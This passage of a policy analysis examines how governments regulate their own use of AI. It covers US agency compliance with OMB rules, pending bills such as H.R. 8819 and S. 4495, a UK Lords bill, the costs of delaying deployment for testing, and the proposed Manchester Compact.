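Langevin attributes much of the problem to staffing. To follow the practices, an agency needs people who can test a model, as well as lawyers, privacy experts, purchasing officers and managers who understand what the results mean for the programme. Some chief AI officers have their own staff, while others hold the post on top of an unrelated job.

The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., which is highly sensitive work. When it published its compliance plan, it was still writing its procedure for waivers, and its AI governance body was still developing its own procedures. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems and a process for tracking waivers.

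Small agencies also need more hours of work per system. Suppose an agency needs 2,000 hours to set up its policies, review board and records, and then 400 hours to test and document each system. An agency with 90 systems would spend 38,000 hours, or about 420 per system, while an agency with one system would spend 2,400. The small agency may also have nobody who can do the work, while the large one can employ specialists full-time.

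Large agencies have lost expertise too. The Biden administration recruited at least 200 AI specialists, but many were still on probation, and so easiest to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting staff. About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025. The government also disbanded digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. A newer programme hires early-career technologists for two-year terms. Langevin considers this emphasis too narrow, because agencies also need people who stay long enough to change how the institution works.

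A lack of staff does not fully explain the April results. Some of the government's largest departments neither replied nor posted an update, and several small bodies reported no high-impact uses. Larger departments have more systems to document, so they could also be short of staff. But Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed systems and completed its entries, which suggests that management priorities matter at least as much as size.

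Agencies could share much of the work. OMB already tells them to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance and to streamline approvals for closely related uses. If ten small agencies buy the same tool to screen the same kind of application, one team could test it and write most of the impact assessment. Each agency would still have to check the tool on its own cases, because a model that works well on applications in English may fail on those in Spanish.

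Alternatively, an agency without the staff could postpone the high-impact use. That seems right when the existing process is tolerable. Delay is harder to accept when that process wrongly refuses a fifth of claims, which is a reason to pay for shared reviewers.

### Bills in Congress

A statute could make the practices harder for a president to rescind and have someone outside the agency check them. Congress has several bills on the subject but has not passed one. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills as of 3 August, lists only one as enacted, and it concerns sexual images published without consent.

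Three proposals show how much a law on agencies' own use of AI could require. The U.S. House's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (H.R. 8819) would make agencies use the NIST risk framework. The Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (S. 4495) is older and much more detailed, and Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, rewrote it in a substitute text. The House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a long discussion draft mainly about AI companies.

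| | H.R. 8819 | S. 4495 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' duties | Use the NIST framework | Assess, test, document and monitor high-risk AI; avoid three banned uses | No new limits on their own AI |
| Outside checks | None in Steptoe's summary | OMB reviews waivers; Congress receives them; GAO audits risk labels | GAO reports once on adoption and obstacles |
| Consequence of failure | None in Steptoe's summary | The agency must stop a use that still falls short when its waiver ends | None for agencies |
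| Status | Introduced 14 May 2026 and sent to the House science committee | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 | Published for comment in June 2026 |

#### H.R. 8819

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 8819 with Zach Nunn, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat. Making the framework compulsory would not change much by itself. According to Tobin-Miyaji, many agencies told OMB in 2024 that they already used it. The framework also sets no minimum that a system must meet.

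The bill could do more through the standards that NIST would write. Steptoe explains that NIST would use the framework to develop standards for agencies' and contractors' use of AI, and would submit those that were ready to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can already make NIST's standards for federal computer systems compulsory, as happened with its encryption standards. If NIST writes standards that a system can fail, a benefits office might have to put its fraud detector through a specific test instead of following general advice to measure risk.

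#### The PREPARED for AI Act

S. 4495 covers much the same systems as M-25-21, because its test is also whether the output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. Unlike M-25-21, it leaves out independent regulatory agencies. It would also ban three uses outright: reading emotions from faces and potentially acting on the result, acting against people because of traits inferred from their biometric data, and scoring people's trustworthiness in ways that may lead to discrimination.

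Before buying AI for a high-risk use, an agency would have to get the vendor to agree to disclose risks, report harmful failures and protect government data. The vendor would also have to describe where the training data came from, how it evaluated the system and what the system cannot do. Vendors and agencies would have to report failures to each other, such as wrongly denying someone a benefit. The agency would then test the system in a real-world setting and arrange reasonable plain-language notice of decisions in which AI played a part.

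The waiver rules in S. 4495 are stricter than those in OMB's M-25-21. Only the agency head or a designated deputy could grant a waiver, so the chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, would not decide alone. The agency would have to send the waiver to Congress within 15 days with a plan to comply. After a year, it would have to comply or stop using the AI, whereas a waiver under M-25-21 can continue indefinitely if the chief AI officer recertifies it every year. However, the bill would also allow waivers on a new ground, that compliance would not be in the national security interest.

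To address relabelling, the bill would also require GAO to report every year for five years on whether agencies were classifying their AI correctly. Agencies would have to state each system's risk level in the public inventories, with a brief explanation, and publish a log of every change. A reader could then see that Energy had relabelled Copilot and what reason it gave. OMB could require the same log without a new law.

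Under the U.S. Senate text, an agency could not deploy a high-risk system before "determining whether the benefits of the use case outweigh the risks". Read literally, this requires an agency to reach a conclusion, but not a favourable one. If the risks outweigh the benefits and the agency cannot reduce them, it "may decide to reevaluate the use case indefinitely". M-25-21 is firmer because it requires the agency to stop. Congress could fix this by allowing deployment only after a favourable finding. The bill also sets no penalties for agencies and gives the public no right to sue.

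#### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the third proposal on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The draft treats companies and agencies differently. A large frontier developer that broke certain audit rules could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A federal AI centre would produce resources to help agencies evaluate systems and would hold meetings twice a year to share good practice. GAO would have a year to report on how well the government was adopting AI and what was slowing adoption. Its recommendations would have to address how to speed up innovation, so GAO would not have to look for agencies that had deployed AI too quickly.

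This difference is defensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since the developers build the most dangerous models. But the draft's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out risks from lawful federal government activity. The draft would help an agency test a benefits model but would not require the agency to test it. It would block state laws on developing AI models but not on using them, so New York could still limit how its own agencies use them.

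The draft's provisions on developers have since moved ahead in a separate bill, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

#### Smaller and broader bills

The American Leadership in AI Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader bill from Lieu and Obernolte, combines more than 20 earlier proposals. One of its titles covers federal AI standards, agency AI officers and GAO reports. The bill had not passed either chamber by August.

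Congress has made more progress with narrow duties. On 23 June the House passed a bill requiring the Small Business Administration to report every year on its use of AI, the benefits and risks, and how it can keep humans involved in decisions. That agency had reported no high-impact uses in April. Another bill would instead forbid Medicare's administrators to test the WISeR model. A ban on one programme is easy to enforce because everyone can see whether it is running, but Congress cannot vote separately on each of the 3,611 uses of AI.

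### A British proposal

In September 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill in Britain's House of Lords. The bill would require public authorities to assess a system's likely effects before using it, publish a record of how it works, and tell people when it had contributed to a decision about them. Authorities would also have to keep logs, and could not buy a system if the vendor's terms or technology prevented them from scrutinising it.

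The bill differs most from the American proposals by offering affected people an independent service for resolving disputes. If an office wrongly stopped a £600 payment, few people would pay a lawyer to recover it, but many might fill in a free form. The service would also receive complaints about the same system from different places, so it could notice a fault that no single claimant could prove. It would need the power to make an authority correct every affected case. Otherwise it would fix cases one at a time, as Australia's tribunals did with Robodebt.

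The Lords gave the bill a second reading in December 2024, but a private member's bill rarely becomes law without the government's support. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025 without these duties.

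## The case for and against stricter rules for governments

A bank and a benefits office may use the same AI model to read the same payslip. S. 4495 and Lord Clement-Jones's bill would both have given the benefits office duties that the bank does not have. Supporters of this difference point to the state's power over the people it deals with. Opponents point mostly to what people lose while they wait for a better system.

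### People who cannot go elsewhere

The argument for a higher standard has three steps:

1. An organisation owes people more care when they cannot avoid it and its mistakes can do them serious harm.
2. Nobody can take a benefit claim to a competing government, and the state can also fine, detain and deport people.
3. The state therefore owes people more care than most private users of the same AI.

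Adams and colleagues reach this conclusion in the Global Index, arguing that public-sector AI carries "the authority of the state" and so needs more accountability, and that governments cannot credibly regulate AI while keeping their own systems hidden. Of the 135 countries they studied, 58% have some framework on AI transparency, but fewer than a third as many require the government to disclose its own systems. They found credible evidence in 35 countries that the government had used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places.

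The second step is becoming more important as governments route access to their services through AI. Washenko (2026), in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, reports that the Trump administration wants its new chatbot, America.gov, to be the main portal for federal services. If it wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never apply, and they can't turn to another provider as a shopper misled by a retailer's chatbot could.

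But people can't easily avoid some private organisations either, such as the only hospital in a rural county. And much of what governments do with AI threatens nobody. The argument therefore supports strict rules for decisions that people cannot escape, but not for regulating a ministry's use of AI for meeting notes more tightly than a bank's. Opponents can also point out that governments already answer to voters and courts in ways that companies do not. However, voters don't get to decide on individual systems such as fraud detectors, and the courts took years to stop Robodebt.

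Disclosure duties do not guarantee good conduct. Adams and colleagues cite the Netherlands as a notable example of openness because it has a public register of government algorithms and a binding law on access to government information. Yet the country's published scores imply that it received the index's maximum penalty, given to governments with at least four documented kinds of unacceptable-risk use. Its openness may be part of the reason, since researchers can document misuse more easily where governments publish more.

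### Rules that outlast an election

One argument for a statute is that a president acting alone can rescind a memorandum, so people who distrust the president could lose its protection when they most want it. Adams and colleagues call for binding minimum rules on public-sector AI partly because such rules can protect rights over time.

American polls suggest that trust in government depends heavily on who is in power. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the parties also switched places on confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation of AI.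 The survey used an online panel that was not a random sample, so small differences mean little. A safeguard that depends on the current administration will reassure different voters each time power changes hands. One written into statute might suit both parties, because each expects to be out of power at some point.

However, even a statute can be weakened or delayed. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a statute can create a duty but leave the details to later rules. A new administration could write those rules loosely. The European Union put its duties for high-risk AI in a statute, but legislators postponed them before they took effect.

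Statutes can also last too long. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that ordinary rulemaking and purchasing often move more slowly than the technology. They cite an estimate that the price of the same model performance fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024. A bill that took those two years to pass could have exempted small agencies from a test because it was too expensive when the bill was drafted, even though they could easily have afforded it by the time the bill passed.

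Congress can avoid most of this problem by choosing carefully what to write into the statute. The statute can require an office to tell claimants when a model contributed to a refusal, offer them a fresh decision and let an outsider inspect the records, because those duties will make sense whatever model the office uses. Test methods and technical standards belong in rules that an agency can revise. The statute would have to set a minimum for those rules and a deadline for writing them, or a hostile administration could leave them unwritten.

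### Do strict rules earn trust?

Some people who want governments to use more AI also want safeguards, because they expect the public to reject AI it does not trust. Kathy Peach of Nesta, a British innovation charity, says the government's adoption plan is "bound to fail" without public support, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, which favours faster adoption, notes that people are more comfortable with AI with safeguards such as explanations and human oversight in place.

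Public trust in government AI is low. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a survey that asked people how confident they were that government AI would achieve six good outcomes. On average across member countries, 35% were not confident of any of them. More people were confident of better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%) than of fair treatment (35%) or the protection of personal data (32%).

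Optimism was by far most closely associated with confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. This is weaker evidence for strict rules than it looks, because the question was about helping businesses and citizens to use technology responsibly, not about rules for the government itself. People who think well of their government may also answer the questions on optimism and regulation favourably, whatever the rules are.

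Two British surveys differ on whether people trust companies more than the state. Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds* reports that 39% trusted central government to use AI responsibly, compared with 55% for banks and 60% for retailers. In a survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 72% were comfortable with government using data to find patterns and trends, and 54% with businesses doing so. The DSIT question was about data rather than AI, which may explain the difference. The National Health Service came top in the first survey, at 63%, so people do not seem to distrust public bodies in general.

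Trust in the regulator may matter as much as the content of the rule. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI TOPLINE* (2026) shows that 67% of American adults had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. A strict rule that an agency enforces on itself is unlikely to reassure them.

The trust argument also conflicts with the claim that people cannot go elsewhere, because an agency can impose a system on people who distrust it but still need their benefits. The OECD found that public resistance was a possible obstacle in almost half the government uses of AI it had reviewed, but resistance can take a long time to change anything. Distrust may do more harm to claimants, if it leads some to withhold information or not to claim. That is a good reason to want trustworthy systems, but it does not prove that strict rules speed up adoption.

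People's views of an AI tool may also depend on how satisfied they are with the service it would improve. Nesta asked members of the public to examine Magic Notes, which writes up social workers' meetings. Only 13% were satisfied with the existing social care process, and after discussion 74% thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks.

### The case for lighter rules

The Trump administration justified its 2025 changes mainly by the need for speed. After it repealed President Biden's order, a new order called for a plan centred on American leadership and the removal of barriers to AI development, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. M-25-21 applied similar reasoning to agencies. Its title also includes "Governance, and Public Trust", so the administration did not present faster adoption as a reason to abandon safeguards.

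The AI-in-Gov Council, a group of contractors, academics and government executives, also wanted lighter oversight. It is led jointly by George Mason University's chief AI officer and an executive of Brillient, a government contractor. Its *AI in Gov US AI RFI Response*, which offers advice for the White House's AI Action Plan, recommends simplifying governance, reducing unnecessary burdens and letting private partners fit the safeguards to each project.

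Letting vendors choose the safeguards makes some sense, because they often know best how their own models fail. But a vendor saves money by choosing weak safeguards. An agency could set the error limit itself, such as 1 wrongful refusal per 1,000 eligible people, and let the vendor decide how to meet it.

The complaint about paperwork is also partly right, because time spent on forms leaves a team less time for testing. Adams and colleagues, who want stricter rules, share part of this concern. They warn that frameworks will not protect people without institutions to carry them out, and only 29 of the 135 countries they cover have an independent oversight body. However, the complaint does not explain OMB's cuts, since M-25-21 kept the long impact assessment and dropped the duty of notice.

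The more serious objection to stricter rules is the harm caused by delay. The OECD lists "risks of inaction" among the dangers of government AI, alongside bias and technical failure, because late adoption can deprive people of better services. It describes promising uses such as a French platform that drafts text and analyses public feedback while officials keep the final decision. It also finds that people satisfied with administrative services tend to trust the civil service more. None of this measures how much AI has improved any service, so estimates of what people lose by waiting are usually guesses.

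### What six months of testing costs

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month and its examiners wrongly refuse 2,000 of them. A vendor offers a tool that should halve that number, but testing it will take six months. If the vendor is right, the examiners will wrongly refuse 12,000 people in that time, when the tool would have wrongly refused 6,000. The wait will leave 6,000 more people without benefits, at least for a time.

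The office is testing the tool because the vendor may be wrong. Suppose a bad tool would double the errors to 4,000 a month. Six months of using it would add 12,000 wrongful refusals. If there is a 10% chance that the tool is bad, using it at once prevents 4,200 wrongful refusals on average (90% of 6,000 minus 10% of 12,000). On these figures the office should not wait. The answer changes with the assumptions:

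| Assumption | Using the tool at once is better if the chance that it is bad is below |
|---|---|
| The office would notice a bad tool within six months | 1 in 3 |
| It would notice only after three years | About 1 in 13 |
| Appeals correct half the examiners' errors but none of the tool's | Never |

The case in the last row could arise if the officials who hear appeals rely on the same tool. Appeals would cut the examiners' errors from 12,000 to 6,000 but would correct none of a good tool's 6,000 errors. Waiting would then add no errors, and the office should fix its appeals process before buying a tool.

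The number of claims does not affect these thresholds, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. But a large office has more results, so it can detect a bad tool sooner if it checks them.

The risk of irreversible harm is not always a reason to wait, either. A veteran's suicide cannot be undone, whether the risk was missed by a predictive model or by clinicians working without one. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the tool's mistakes would be harder to undo than those of the existing process, or if the office cannot tell which process makes more mistakes.

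The office should also ask what the six months are for. Experts could decide 500 old claims again in about a month. If the tool wrongly refused 10% of them, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points either way, which is enough to show that it does better than examiners who wrongly refuse 20%. The other five months might be spent checking rare cases, attacks and differences between groups. These are important, but not all of them need to delay a limited start.

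In the meantime, the office could use the tool more safely. Examiners would decide every claim as before, and the tool would flag refusals that look wrong so that a second examiner can review them. Suppose that for every 1,000 claims the tool flags 150 refusals, and the second examiner corrects 80 of them. Over six months, 4,800 more people would receive benefits, and the extra reading would take about 3,000 hours. If the tool turned out to be useless, the office would have wasted those hours but would not have wrongly refused any more people than before. A fraud detector has no similarly safe way to start, because its purpose is to stop payments.

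### Buying power and vendors who leave

Governments buy a lot of software, so strict purchasing rules could improve products for everyone. Prabhakar and colleagues note that such rules can make good practice a condition of selling to the state. Once a vendor has measured how often its model misreads payslips for a benefits office, it can give a bank the same figures at almost no extra cost.

Contractors reply that vendors may stop selling to the government. The Coalition for Government Procurement made this argument against GSA's AI clause. Both predictions can be right, because some vendors need government contracts more than others. A firm that sells only software for government benefits programs has to comply. A frontier developer with millions of private customers may prefer to lose the sale. Anthropic, for example, gave up Pentagon work over two restrictions it considered essential.

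A government should therefore be selective about what it demands. It would be foolish to lose the best available model over the format of a report. But an office cannot know whether a model is the best available if the vendor will not let it test the model on its own claims. Colombia's 2025 directive on state algorithms offers a compromise on secrecy. It calls for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation, so a vendor that explains its system properly may be able to keep its code secret.

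Buying power can also spread bad rules. Critics of GSA's neutrality terms feared that vendors would change the answers they give the public to please officials. The market argument therefore strengthens the case for a rule that is already justified, but is not enough to justify one by itself.

### Emergencies and executive discretion

The Pentagon's argument against limits set by vendors also applies to limits set by statute. Legislators cannot foresee every threat, and a president who must wait for Congress to amend a definition may act too late to save lives. Elected leaders are also accountable for the outcome.

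This argument is strong during an attack like the recent one on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers used AI tools, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If the department had wanted to use an untested AI tool to block the intruders, requiring a six-month test first would have been absurd.

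The argument is much weaker for a surveillance programme that runs for years, because officials have time to test it and ask for permission. A general exemption for security covers both cases. It also removes the rules where other protections are weakest, because people cannot appeal against surveillance they don't know about, as they could against a refused benefit. A statute could instead allow emergency use for, say, 14 days, with full logs and a review afterwards by outsiders with security clearance. Officials could still act quickly, but would have to justify their actions before continuing.

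### Middle positions

Legislators could reserve strict rules for decisions that cannot be reversed, a middle course between requiring all seven practices for every use of AI and requiring none. Spain's binding 2024 policy on AI in the courts makes a similar distinction. According to the OECD, it permits AI for summaries and routine administration but prohibits automated decisions without human oversight.

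Whether a decision can be reversed depends on the person affected as well as the decision. If an office wrongly refuses a benefit and pays it six months late, with interest, a claimant with savings will recover, but one who was evicted in the third month will not get the home back. A rule based on reversibility should therefore account for what happens to people before the office can correct the error. The office could make more of its decisions reversible by continuing payments during an appeal.

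Another option is to replace required procedures with targets for results. An office could use any system and paperwork it liked, as long as it wrongly refused no more than 1 eligible person in 1,000. Such targets reward good work and go out of date slowly. But an office could meet this one by approving everyone, so it would need a second target for wrongful payments. A small office would decide too few claims to prove that it had met either target. And a missed target would be discovered only after claimants had been harmed. Targets work best with some testing beforehand and an outsider to measure the results.

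Legislators sometimes add an expiry date to a rule so that they have to reconsider it. It may be better to put the expiry date on the permission to use an AI system. For example, an office might have to renew its authority to use a fraud detector every year, based on the detector's results on live claims. If the office neglected to renew, it would have to stop using the detector, and the safeguard would stay in place. Useful systems would need a short grace period.

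Staged deployment has the widest appeal. The OECD suggests that governments begin with services where the public already expects benefits, and move to more sensitive ones as they build credibility. But success with appointment reminders is little evidence that a model can judge disability claims. Introducing a single use in stages is more informative. The benefits office could give the new tool 1% of its claims, or 100 a month, and have experts check every result. If the tool doubled the examiners' errors, it would wrongly refuse about 40 people in the first month instead of 20. The office would see the problem after harming about 20 extra people, compared with 2,000 if it had used the tool on every claim.

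But a fault that affects 1 claim in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among those 100 claims. Staged deployment can reveal common faults after few claims but is poor at catching rare ones, so it can shorten the test before launch but cannot replace the search for unusual cases. The rule also needs to specify who decides when to move to the next stage, and the manager who wants the system should not decide alone.

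### What the Manchester Compact would ask of governments

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. These mainly concern the companies that develop AI, but the table shows what each would mean if a government applied it to its own benefits department.

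| Proposed guardrail | Equivalent for a benefits department |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Officials can detect bad refusals, stop the system and reopen the cases |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | The department publishes its assessments and reports its own failures |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Inspectors from outside the department can test its systems |
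| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | The department shows that claimants are better off than before |

Britain does not yet impose most of these duties on itself, because its AI Playbook is only guidance and Parliament has not passed Lord Clement-Jones's bill. Oli Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, expects the Burnham government to keep speeding up the use of AI in public services, including in the health service and in writing laws.

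The first guardrail would be hard for anyone to meet in full. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the heads of the AI Security Institute say there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. If the guardrail required proof that AI does what people want, departments would have to stop using frontier models. They could meet the second half of the guardrail much sooner, by limiting what an agent can do and ensuring that officials can stop it.

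The compact is still a proposal. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Even if the G20 adopts them, a claimant could not rely on its declaration in court unless Parliament turned it into law, because G20 declarations are political commitments.

Burnham's plans for cyber security already treat the state more leniently than some companies. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services, such as water and energy, report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would impose tougher fines on those that neglect security. Ministers have promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to government services, even though the Department for Work and Pensions has just suffered such an attack.
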